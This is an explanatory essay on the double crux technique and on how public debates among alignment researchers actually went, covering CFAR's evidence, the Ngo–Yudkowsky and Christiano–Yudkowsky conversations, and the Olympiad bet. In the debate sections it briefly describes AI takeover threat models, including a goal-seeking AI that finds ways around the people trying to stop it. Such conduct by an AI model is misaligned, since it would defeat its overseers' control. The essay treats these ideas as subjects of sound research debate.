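Lewis suspected that people defend double crux by substituting a claim that is easier to defend. When asked why anyone should look for a shared crux, they answer that people should be collaborative and willing to change their minds. Nobody disputes that, but people can do both without double crux. And if the technique works only for people who already have these habits, they might do just as well with any sensible way of talking. Lewis thought "look for key considerations" conveyed everything useful in double crux in words that outsiders would understand.

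Sabien replied that the technique may be a way of *acquiring* the habits. People who know an experiment is about breathing start to breathe oddly, so an experimenter might measure their breathing while they do sums. Similarly, Sabien had found that telling people to be open-minded did little, but telling them to search for cruxes made them more open-minded.

CFAR ran an informal comparison at one workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But nobody had told the other group to make their disagreements specific, and Sabien acknowledged that this could explain the difference. That may well be right, since Tyre attributes most of the method's power to being specific.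 Lewis found the result interesting and regretted that CFAR had not written it up.

Tyre was less attached to the full procedure than Sabien was. Tyre thought most of its value came from using single moves in ordinary conversation, such as asking what would change your own mind. Tyre also used one-sided methods much more often than the symmetrical one, partly because the other person does not need to know anything about them. Tyre and Lewis therefore disagree little about Lewis's fifth claim.

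### The philosophers' alternative

Lewis thought that excellent philosophers already disagree better than people who use double crux. As he described it, they go through roughly these steps:

1. They notice that their credences in some claim are far apart.
2. Each offers the considerations that seem to push their own credence up or down the most.
3. They rank these by how much each could move them, taking into account how firmly they hold their views on it and how far they disagree about it.
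4. They discuss the considerations in that order, and move on when the next one looks more likely to be productive.

Ranking considerations this way can give a different answer from looking for a double crux. Suppose a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by moral duties, disagree about euthanasia. Their moral theories are probably a double crux. Giving up utilitarianism might move the utilitarian's credence by 60 points, but the chance of that happening in one evening may be 1 percent, for an expected movement of 0.6 points. Changing their mind about whether legal safeguards protect vulnerable patients might move the utilitarian's credence by only 15 points, but the chance of that may be 20 percent, for an expected movement of 3 points, so the two should discuss the safeguards.

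The philosophers' approach also doesn't require the same argument to matter to both people. They can discuss an argument that matters to one person, then one that matters to the other. The approach gives them a reason to stop as well. When Lewis discovered he had missed an important consideration, he often thought it better to read about it than to keep talking. He guessed that reading a book is surprisingly often a better use of time than talking to an opponent, if the aim is accurate beliefs.

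The evidence for these claims is no better than the evidence for double crux, since it consists of Lewis's observations of philosophers he admired. A reader asked for a case in which two philosophers started far apart and discussion moved one of them a long way. The closest Lewis could think of was Ludwig Wittgenstein, who came to reject much of his own early work and gave much of the credit to the economist Piero Sraffa. Lewis also accepted that the skill he described is rare even among philosophers. Sabien thought it unfair to compare a class of a few hours with a lifetime's practice, and his goal for double crux had been the more modest one of giving beginners some of that skill.

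### How often people find one

CFAR asked participants at its workshops whether they had found a double crux when they practiced the method. At the end of the double crux class, participants paired off, chose a disagreement and tried the method for about 20 minutes, with staff nearby to help. Of 124 participants, 49 percent reported finding a double crux. Those who found one rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.6 for the others.

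That difference is small if finding a double crux is supposed to make the conversation worthwhile. Having a good topic seems to have mattered more. People who easily found an interesting disagreement rated the conversation 8.1, compared with 7.1 for those who struggled to find one. These results fit Lewis's view that most of the benefit comes from elsewhere, though they are only ratings by people who had just taken the class.

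Instructors' estimates are much lower than 49 percent. In a discussion of the handbook version, an instructor guessed that about a third of beliefs have a real crux, meaning one claim that carries 60 to 90 percent of the weight. The instructor thought most people would guess 5 percent. A reader pointed out that if two people each independently have a crux a third of the time, both will have one in about a tenth of disagreements. The two cruxes also have to match, so double cruxes should exist in perhaps 5 percent of disagreements. The instructor agreed that this sounded about right.

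In the argument with Lewis, Sabien had said what results would count against the technique. Sabien would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70 percent of disagreements, would lean toward giving up work on it at 10 to 25 percent, and would be confused by anything lower. A rate of 5 percent falls in that last range. According to the instructor, CFAR had by then moved toward the "spirit of double crux", which meant looking for your own cruxes, making claims concrete and assuming that the other person has reasons. Lewis would have had few objections to that approach.

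Participants chose their own topics and may have picked easy ones, which could explain some of the gap between 49 and 5 percent. Another reader suggested that a beginner eager to please an admired teacher might invent a crux and sincerely believe in it. The instructor found this plausible, but said the estimate of one third already allowed for it and was based on later cases where people learned the answer to a supposed crux and could see whether their minds changed.

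Matching cruxes may be especially rare when one side's argument has several steps. Suppose someone expects a catastrophe because they think that companies will build AI more capable than people, that it will have goals of its own, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Each step is a crux for them, because the argument fails without it. But a skeptic who rejects all three will still be a skeptic after accepting any one of them. The two have a double crux only if the skeptic rejects exactly one step. The reader who made the 5 percent calculation suspected that when one side's belief needs all of its supports, the other side typically has several reasons for disbelief, each sufficient on its own.

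### What CFAR's evidence can show

Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but recalled mostly cases between CFAR staff, who knew the method unusually well and presumably trusted each other. Sabien thought critics were also ignoring several hundred people who had learned it at workshops, many of whom found it useful. Lewis answered that alternative medicine has millions of satisfied customers too. The teachers had developed the technique themselves, and participants had paid thousands of dollars and enjoyed the company, so both groups could be biased in its favor without being dishonest.

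CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by Dan Keys, surveyed participants shortly before a workshop and again about a year later. The workshops took place between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. On average, they reported being happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work in the second survey. The largest gains were in how well they planned and carried out projects (0.45 standard deviations) and in whether their emotions helped them pursue their goals (0.41).

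The study provides almost no evidence about disagreement. As Keys acknowledged, it did not focus on how people form beliefs. Its closest measure was three questions about useful conversations, such as whether participants had recently talked with someone about biases in their own thinking. The combined score rose by 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. Keys found no change in cognitive biases either, but the study was too small to detect most of those biases in the first place. The workshops may not have included double crux, which Sabien could date only to some time before October 2015.

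Even the gains are hard to interpret, because the study had no control group and relied on self-reports. Keys discussed both problems. The alumni's conscientiousness rose by 0.24 standard deviations, while people in their twenties normally gain only about 0.03 a year. Self-reporting is the more serious problem. The workshops taught that it is good to plan for obstacles and to get your emotions working for you, so alumni may have learned which answers sound best. Keys therefore put less trust in those answers, which contributed to the two largest gains. If the 61 people who never replied had not changed, the true effects would be about 30 percent smaller.

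CFAR ran a small randomized trial in 2012, and in 2015 a member of the control group complained that it had never published the results. Keys replied that the trial had been too small to be informative, but that not publishing it was a mistake. Keys later wrote on LessWrong, as Dan, that standard psychological measures are mainly a sanity check on whether the workshops do something, because no existing test closely matches what CFAR means by rationality. In CFAR's next evaluation, staff read alumni's survey answers and judged that 18 percent of workshop participants had moved to a substantially more valuable career path with significant help from CFAR.

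### Requests for a public example

Readers kept asking CFAR for an example of a double crux that anyone could read or watch. One wrote that much depended on having such an example, and that offering to demonstrate the method to each skeptic in turn "doesn't scale". A defender agreed that the lack of an example justified some skepticism, but said examples were scarce because double crux works best in private, for instance on a walk, where people feel freer. The defender added that a public double crux needs a topic that matters enough for people to use the method in earnest, but not so much that they worry about how they look.

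Sabien complained that no skeptic had ever asked to do a double crux in public. The reader who wanted an example turned down an offer to do one because they lacked time. Lewis also declined, reasoning that if several hundred satisfied participants had not persuaded him, one more should not, even if he was that participant.

A few written accounts of double crux existed. Two LessWrong users, Raemon and gjm, posted what they called an actual example, and the writer Sarah Constantin described a conversation about the value of the rationalist community's intellectual work. Lewis read both and thought the participants behaved admirably, but he could not find a double crux in either. The cruxes Raemon and gjm named looked to him like considerations they thought important. He was hardly a neutral judge, but defenders of double crux had themselves pointed to these examples.

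### Whether to aim for agreement

Aiming for agreement may be a mistake even when two people reach it. In a 2023 list of guidelines for discussion, Sabien told people to "aim for convergence on truth" and to behave as if others were doing the same. In *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, Zack Davis asked what aiming for "convergence" adds to aiming for "truth".

Davis compared debates to prediction markets. Suppose a market puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 85 percent, and a trader named Kimber thinks it is 80. For 15 cents she can buy a share that pays a dollar if it stays dry, and she thinks the share is worth 20 cents. She makes money only by disagreeing with the market and being right. Similarly, people contribute to a debate only by pointing out what the others have missed or got wrong. If everyone does this well, they may end up agreeing, but only as a side effect.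 Davis thought clarifying real disagreements was worth more than "steering towards fake agreement".

The reply *on aiming for convergence on truth* argued that Davis had misread the guideline. Sabien had warned people against trying to converge on each other and told them to look for more of what is true. The goal was to learn and to teach, and agreement was the expected result. Even Kimber's trade brings her and the market closer, because buying the shares pushes the price toward 80 percent. A commenter under *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting* added that traders with private information gain by keeping it secret. Double crux instead requires each person to reveal exactly what would change their mind.

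The remaining dispute was over whether the other person's motives matter. Davis saw no need for cooperation, because he could judge an opponent's arguments on their merits however hostile the opponent was. The example in the reply was of two people debating a difficult physics question before an audience that knows little about it. If one does the calculation carefully and the other gives a persuasive but vague argument, the audience will probably believe the vague one. Most people who follow debates about AI are in the same position as that audience, so Davis's advice works better for experts than for most followers of these debates.

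Davis later wrote in *disagreement comes from the dark world* that two honest reasoners should reach the same answer "because it is the answer", not because they are cooperating. This is a good reason not to make agreement the goal, since agreement is better evidence when nobody was trying to produce it. An onlooker learns a good deal about the institute if Nora and Omar check the results separately and each arrive at 60 percent, but nothing if they settle on 60 percent because they are tired of arguing.

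## Public debates between alignment researchers

Double cruxes should be hardest to find in long-running arguments between experts, but these arguments are also the closest thing to the public example of the technique that readers kept asking CFAR for. In the debates with the best written records, both sides knew the community's norms and took AI risk seriously.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on fast takeoff

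Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held the first of these debates on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, eight years before Sabien's essay on double crux. Yudkowsky thought a small team might one day write a program that could improve its own design. Each improvement would make the program better at finding the next, so it might go from harmless to unstoppable in weeks or even hours, before anyone else caught up. Hanson replied that most innovations are small, come from many places and spread through trade and copying. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, but neither had let one village or one factory take over the world. He also thought that computer copies of human brains would probably arrive before a hand-written program of that kind.

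Hanson and Yudkowsky were unusually clear about what divided them. In a post called *Setting the Stage*, Hanson wrote that they seemed to agree that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. He thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-written program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

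Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on the question but not on the answer, and they spent much of the debate on how anyone could know the answer. Hanson trusted generalizations, such as those economists use to explain growth, that had already been tested on many past cases. Yudkowsky thought none of those cases resembled a mind redesigning itself. They debated again in person in 2011, and each kept his main position. By the standard that Hanson and Cowen had set in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, at least one of Hanson and Yudkowsky was doing something wrong.

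In 2021 Yudkowsky looked back on his debate with Hanson in chats with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In the first chat, he and Ngo discussed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each kind of task. GPT-3 had a simple design and could do many kinds of tasks, and Yudkowsky thought this was even further from Hanson's view than his own predictions had been.

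In a later chat, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what Yudkowsky had got wrong. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest argument in his public debate with Hanson, and had missed the duller possibility that people would get powerful systems just by using far more computing power. He blamed this error in his forecast mainly on "letting myself be influenced by the whole audience", which had been taking Hanson's arguments very seriously.

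Hanson was still unpersuaded in July 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, who described his own position as similar to Yudkowsky's. Shapira put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, and Hanson put it below 1 percent. To prepare, Shapira had recorded a practice episode in which he argued Hanson's side as strongly as he could, much as someone might rehearse for an ideological Turing test. Hanson's estimate was about the same as in 2008, despite the major advances in AI since then, though the figures are not directly comparable because the earlier ones concerned a sudden takeover by one program rather than disaster of any kind.

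### The format of the 2021 conversations

The community's most ambitious attempt to argue out its differences took place between September and November 2021. MIRI published the chat logs of these discussions, which run to about 200,000 words. Yudkowsky took part in most of the discussions. The other participants included Ngo; Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy; Rohin Shah of DeepMind; the researcher Carl Shulman; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

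Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated the exchanges between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The two typed in a chatroom, usually with others watching. On the first day they planned two 90-minute blocks with a break between them. Ngo then wrote summaries of both positions in a shared document, where Yudkowsky and others could comment. The editors fixed typos, reworded a few confusing sentences and moved some messages so that replies followed what they answered. They removed no substantive content except the names of people who preferred not to be cited.

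The conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky resembled double crux in several ways. A third person watched, the participants restated each other's arguments, and they often asked whether a point was a crux. But they did not begin by writing down their cruxes or credences. Yudkowsky later explained in a preface that he had come with things he wanted to say while Ngo had come to ask questions, so he sometimes seemed to be dodging them. He thought it would have looked better if both had stated their positions first.

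The conversations also lacked most of Tyre's ideal conditions for double crux. Ngo and Yudkowsky had no decision to make together, and they knew that strangers would read every line. Yudkowsky kept some of his reasons secret. When they discussed how a well-meaning group might use powerful AI to stop others from destroying the world, his standard example was tiny machines that would melt the world's graphics chips. He said this was a stand-in for a different plan he preferred not to name. He also would not describe how he thought people might build general AI. If such a theory was true, he told Ngo, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it was false, an argument that relied on it would be unsound.

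Yudkowsky kept quiet about some of his cruxes, which is a serious obstacle for double crux. He may have been right to keep quiet, but then those cruxes could not be examined in a public debate.

### Must powerful AI be a dangerous planner?

Yudkowsky began from the pivotal act, something the first people to build general AI could do to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. He thought they would have between three months and two years to do it, and that any AI capable of such an act would have to search possible plans for ones that lead to a chosen result. He called this "consequentialism" and thought it very dangerous by default, because a system good at reaching results will also find ways around the people trying to stop it.

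He doubted that developers could get the useful part of this ability without the dangerous part. By analogy, he said nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also making it nearly able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common.

Ngo expected understanding the world and pursuing goals to be easier to separate. He argued that people seek power partly because they evolved in harsh conditions where doing so was an advantage. An AI trained to make predictions and answer questions would not have that history, so it might understand the world much better than people do while being much worse at pursuing goals over months or years. If so, people could use it to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI do what its makers intend) before anyone built a more dangerous AI.

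Ngo and Yudkowsky found a promising crux within about 15 minutes. Ngo suggested that the pivotal act might be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do this would already be extremely dangerous, and that it would make more sense to use a less demanding pivotal act first. "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end," Ngo wrote, and asked whether it was a crux for Yudkowsky that an AI could be much more intelligent than people but much less inclined to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if certain problems turned out not to involve searching for good results. He then explained why other people tend to miss what such problems have in common.

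Ngo and Yudkowsky then moved from alignment research to mathematics, which Ngo thought was a clearer case. He suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He thought such a system might well be possible, and said that if a proof alone could save the world, building such a system would immediately become the obvious line of research. However, he didn't know of any pivotal act that consisted of proving theorems. The claim therefore did not meet Sabien's first condition, because the two men did not clearly disagree about it.

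During the break, Soares proposed a crux: whether a system capable of a pivotal act would by default use its outputs to "optimize the future", unless people did a lot of technical work to prevent it. He was curious whether both men agreed that this was a crux, but asked them not to get sidetracked by answering. Ngo answered anyway, writing that it was a crux for the act of doing better alignment research and maybe for some others, "but not all (or necessarily most) of them". Yudkowsky's next message was about something else. A facilitator following Tyre's four moves would have stopped to get both answers, since the purpose of double crux is to find a crux that both people share.

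The two men also differed in how well they could state each other's views. Ngo repeatedly summarized Yudkowsky, who corrected his wording. For example, Ngo had written that methods for aligning AI "will not be good enough", and Yudkowsky insisted that this was a forecast about the current course, not an inevitability. When Ngo asked for a summary in return, Yudkowsky replied, "I'm not sure I could summarize your position in a non-straw way." This candid reply fits his view that people should not invent better arguments for someone they are talking to. But after more than two hours, he still could not say why Ngo thought theorem-proving was relevant.

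Yudkowsky then asked Ngo to predict why he considered science more dangerous than mathematics. Ngo guessed that people would have to understand and judge the results, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was one factor. Ngo then guessed that science requires a lot of real-world knowledge. This was close to Yudkowsky's second factor, that a scientific AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. Yudkowsky added a third, that planning an experiment means searching for actions with particular consequences. Neither Sabien nor Tyre lists this exercise, but it seems a quick way to find out how much of an opponent's reasoning one has understood.

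Much of the rest concerned whether "consequentialism" was a good concept. Yudkowsky compared learning to see it everywhere to a child learning that numbers can be added in any order. Some people grasp this from one example, while others have to practise with apples and then with money. He thought most people needed "homework exercises", but said he didn't know which ones to set. Without them, he expected people to accept that one design for a safe but powerful AI fails and then invent a more complicated one, as inventors of perpetual motion machines do.

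Ngo wanted a reason to trust the concept before studying it in depth. In a later exchange quoted by Shah and Yudkowsky, he compared his position to hearing the financier George Soros say that an event confirms Soros's theory of markets. A vague theory can seem to explain anything afterward. If Yudkowsky could not convey the idea itself, Ngo would accept impressive predictions that had been made from it in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, because people expect advance predictions from a theory like Newton's, such as the existence of an undiscovered planet, but not from probability theory.

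Yudkowsky has a point, since a tool for organizing thought can be useful without making forecasts. But Ngo's request for forecasts was reasonable, because he couldn't see the pattern and had to decide how much to trust someone who said they could. Hanson and Yudkowsky had reached nearly the same impasse in 2008.

Some of the disagreement was only about words. In the conversation of 14 September, Ngo discovered that he had misread Yudkowsky's remark that survival would take a "miracle". Ngo thought this meant an event with a negligible chance, but Yudkowsky meant a welcome departure from what he expected, and thought people should prepare to take advantage of one. Yudkowsky put the chance of being saved that way below 10 percent. Ngo then wrote that he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about how AI systems think.

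In October Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find an experiment whose result they would predict differently. Ngo proposed giving someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then testing whether they answered questions better than GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison would be unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. Ngo then imagined a later model that could debate a professor of economics and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky said a model could do this without being able to do science, if it was repeating arguments from the internet. He didn't much trust journals to tell good science from nonsense, so a machine-written paper that passed review would prove little to him. Ngo pointed out that this made it harder to find tests on which their predictions differed.

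Ngo and Yudkowsky again came closer to agreement on mathematics. Ngo predicted that machines would be able to do it "shallowly", by combining many simple patterns, and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science. Ngo concluded, "But I guess we're not finding strong disagreements here either." The AI proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence about whether Ngo or Yudkowsky was right.

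Both men gave some ground:

- Ngo withdrew a claim that minds naturally follow rules as readily as they pursue results, calling his original version far too general.
- After they talked through what it would take to invent nanotechnology, Ngo found Yudkowsky's position "more compelling" and had more sympathy for the idea that general intelligence would arrive with a sharp jump. It also made him expect general AI to take longer.
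- Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's argument that people evolved to be unusually adaptable because each child has to relearn what its parents knew.
- Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. He also thought that the range of ability between a village idiot and Einstein was a little wider than he used to believe, which would give AI more distance to cover.

None of this settled the main question. Soares ended by listing two remaining cruxes: whether "deep generality" is a good concept that predicts when AI becomes dangerous, and how easily people could end the period of greatest risk using politics or harmless AI alone. These were more specific than "is alignment hard?", but close to where the two men had started a month earlier.

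Shah, who summarized the debate for a newsletter, wished it had focused on whether limited AI could do better alignment research than people, since this looked like "a major crux". Ngo had named almost the same claim in the first fifteen minutes. Shah sent his summary to both debaters, and Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "his main argument", because he had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions. Shah then asked, two months after the conversations began, whether dropping the argument would make almost no difference to Yudkowsky's pessimism or refuting it would make a big difference. This question is Tyre's second move.

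### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Christiano expected takeoff to be gradual. He thought systems like GPT-3 were already roughly the right technology, and that their effects would grow fairly predictably as developers spent more on them. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build general AI. He expected the discovery to come as a surprise, and the resulting AI to quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

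In a conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra explained their disagreement by comparing AI to aviation, which had little effect on travel until decades of investment had followed the Wright brothers' first flight. Christiano thinks AI has already had its equivalent of that flight, perhaps in 2012 with AlexNet, a program that recognized images far better than earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks the equivalent will be general AI itself.

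Christiano and Shulman drew on the history of other technologies, in which sudden leaps have been rare. Yudkowsky discussed this evidence at length, but said he was mostly trying to understand why they found it persuasive. He saw no connection between AI and the record of bridges or nuclear weapons. The history could not be a double crux because it did not affect his view of AI.

They then looked for bets, and Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying people like Christiano get surprised by reality, and thought anyone who believed this should be able to name a future surprise. Yudkowsky retreated to the weaker claim that Christiano's way of reasoning seemed to work badly when Yudkowsky tried to use it.

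Cotra suggested betting on how many of a chosen set of AI benchmarks would rise faster than their past trends. Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would both look up how often such trends had broken before and give about the same answer. Each thought his own theory fitted the present world well and the other's should have predicted something odder. If both give a benchmark an 80 percent chance of staying on trend, the result can't favor either of them, even if they disagree widely about the final outcome.

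The best candidate came from asking what they should not expect to see again. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea did more good than using four times as much computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-3. Christiano doubted that it met this standard, then checked the original paper. On its two translation tests, the gain was equivalent to using about 100 times as much computing power for English to German and 10 times as much for English to French. He accepted this as evidence against his view and wrote, "so I guess lesson learned". But he still predicted that such leaps would shrink as more people worked on each problem, while Yudkowsky expected more leaps that big.

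Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about something they could observe. Christiano said it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind beat Google's other AI lab on translation within a year with a tenth of the computing power. But this was not a full double crux, because Yudkowsky's view allowed such leaps without requiring them, so a year without one would have been only weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky also doubted that companies would publish the figures needed to check.

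Other possible signs had similar problems:

| Event | Whose view it would support | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company spends more than $50 billion on one AI model | Christiano's, slightly | Yudkowsky's view also allows it |
| A company spends $10 trillion on one model, or fairly good programmers ordinarily earn $20 million a year | Christiano's, strongly | It might happen only very late, so its absence proves little |
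| AI could run factories that build factories, but has little effect on the economy | Yudkowsky's | People have to agree on what the AI could do |
| A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before AI speeds up the economy | Yudkowsky's, slightly | Christiano didn't find it very surprising |

Yudkowsky suggested the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky guessed that the chance of a proof before the end of the world was about 40 percent if the end came within five years, and 65 percent if it took longer. In November 2026, just over five years later, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found a proof with the company's AI, Claude.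 The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. World economic growth was still far below 7 percent.

As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end, so people could dispute whether the proof counts as automated. If it does, Yudkowsky gets some credit. But 65 percent is only about twice one in three, and 40 percent is barely higher than one in three. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should therefore favor Yudkowsky by at most two to one after the proof. The proof carries little weight in their debate, dramatic as it sounds, because they had not disagreed about it very much.

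### The Olympiad bet

They did eventually agree on one public bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best high school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in February 2022:

- **The event:** an AI built before the contest does well enough for a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits.
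- **The probabilities:** Christiano said 8 percent. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as 16.
- **A second prediction:** Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.
- **The stakes:** no money, but "1 bit of epistemic credit" for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold.

Yudkowsky gave the event a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. If it happened, an onlooker could double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, which amounts to one bit of credit. If it did not, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano originally recommended this adjustment, then moved it to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

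Christiano also said in advance that if an AI won gold, he might raise his credence that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his credence in a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Double crux asks for this kind of commitment, and readers can use it to calculate how much the bet mattered to him. Given his 8 percent chance of an AI winning gold, his credence in a hard takeoff if none did had to be about 28 percent to be consistent (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.28 ≈ 0.3). Losing the bet would therefore raise his credence in a hard takeoff by 20 points, while winning would lower it by about 2.

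Christiano warned that the bet would provide little evidence about most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. Few people had worked on theorem-proving, so a leap there would not show that leaps were likely in crowded fields. There was also little trend to extrapolate. The two had looked for questions that would test these things, and for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreements that would be settled in time.

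The terms needed clarifying as the deadline approached. A comment, evidently by Christiano, on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* ruled out partial credit, adjusting a system after seeing the problems, and running a hundred systems and reporting the best. It also addressed confusion over dates, because Christiano had been predicting results for an AI built before each contest, while Yudkowsky had once referred to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

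In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong post from that month, gives OpenAI's score as 35 out of 42, enough for gold. According to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. The result meant that Yudkowsky had won his bet with Christiano. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

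Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem fared better. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, although it took longer than the contest allows. Contestants found that problem the hardest that year, and only five solved it. But it did not count as the hardest under Christiano's rule, which picked problem 3 instead when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

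The gold medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With a different mix of problems, similar systems might have missed gold or shown much more. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, noting that with four contests to choose from, one might well be easy for a machine.

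Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky seems to have published how the result changed his view of takeoff. If Christiano followed his plan, he went from thinking a hard takeoff unlikely to being undecided. That would be a large change, but it would not bring him to Yudkowsky's position. The bet was precise enough to settle, but after three years one commenter under the old post had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

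### Who changed their mind

Ngo concluded from the 2021 conversations that he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes toward high-level abstractions, a difference that was hard to pin down and even harder to resolve. He expected more debate to run into the same problem and thought it would be more productive to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to reach the same conclusions independently, then look for new explanations that might lead to clearer cruxes.

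This goes well beyond passing an ideological Turing test. It may be the only way to assess an idea that its holder can't put into words, but it requires one side to do nearly all the work, and few people have the time to do it for every thinker who claims to see a pattern that others miss. In a discussion after the series ended, Christiano attributed more of the trouble to style, describing moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky think about the future and larger ones in how they communicate.

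Some in the community later judged that the conversations had influenced readers but not the debaters. The debaters did largely keep their main conclusions, though smaller changes are recorded in the logs. The claim about readers is plausible but harder to check, because those who wrote about being influenced were self-selected. Tallinn, who followed the first conversation and commented on it, said he had learned several new things, including Ngo's point about children having to relearn what their parents knew. His comment is clear evidence that an onlooker learned something, but not that he changed sides.

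Christiano's change of mind about the Olympiad is the clearest in the record. He first thought a gold medal by 2025 was completely out of reach. Within a week he had raised his probability to 8 percent, though AI had made no visible progress in that time. Yudkowsky's challenge had made him look up old problems and the scores needed for a medal. He had competed himself, and he concluded that people tend to overestimate how hard a task is for machines when they know the task well. He changed his mind by making the question specific and then checking the facts, which fits Tyre's view of where most of the method's power comes from.

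Larger changes of mind have taken longer. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky wrote a reply. In 2016 Karnofsky announced that he had changed his mind about several important questions, including how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI. The public exchange may have started this change, but it can't explain all of it, because he had also spent those four years talking to researchers privately while AI improved rapidly.

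LessWrong tried to make such exchanges easier in October 2023 by adding a feature for dialogues, in which two or more people write to each other on a shared page and publish the result. A month later Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, brought together Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch to discuss when AI would transform the world. Habryka's introduction gave their median estimates of how long it would take before AI could do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely: 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. They wrote for three hours, first about the gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra and then about the larger one between those two and Erdil.

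Starting with numerical forecasts for a single defined event was an improvement on the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, who took more than a week to discover that they might disagree less than they thought. But the aim was to find out where the three participants disagreed, and a forecast with a median of 40 years could take decades to check.

Events sometimes answer a question sooner than anyone debating it expects. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei to forecast AI's progress in mathematics. Wei predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems much easier than those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. He recalled this forecast in July 2025, when, as a researcher at OpenAI, he announced a gold medal result at the Olympiad for a model he had helped to build.

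## A structured test with skeptics of AI risk

Everyone who argued in the 2021 conversations took AI risk seriously, and nobody recorded their credences systematically before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, later ran the closest thing to a measured trial of searching for cruxes about AI. In April and May 2023, it paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to look for cruxes together for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

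### The tournament that came first

The test grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 169 people took part. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They discussed their forecasts for months and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

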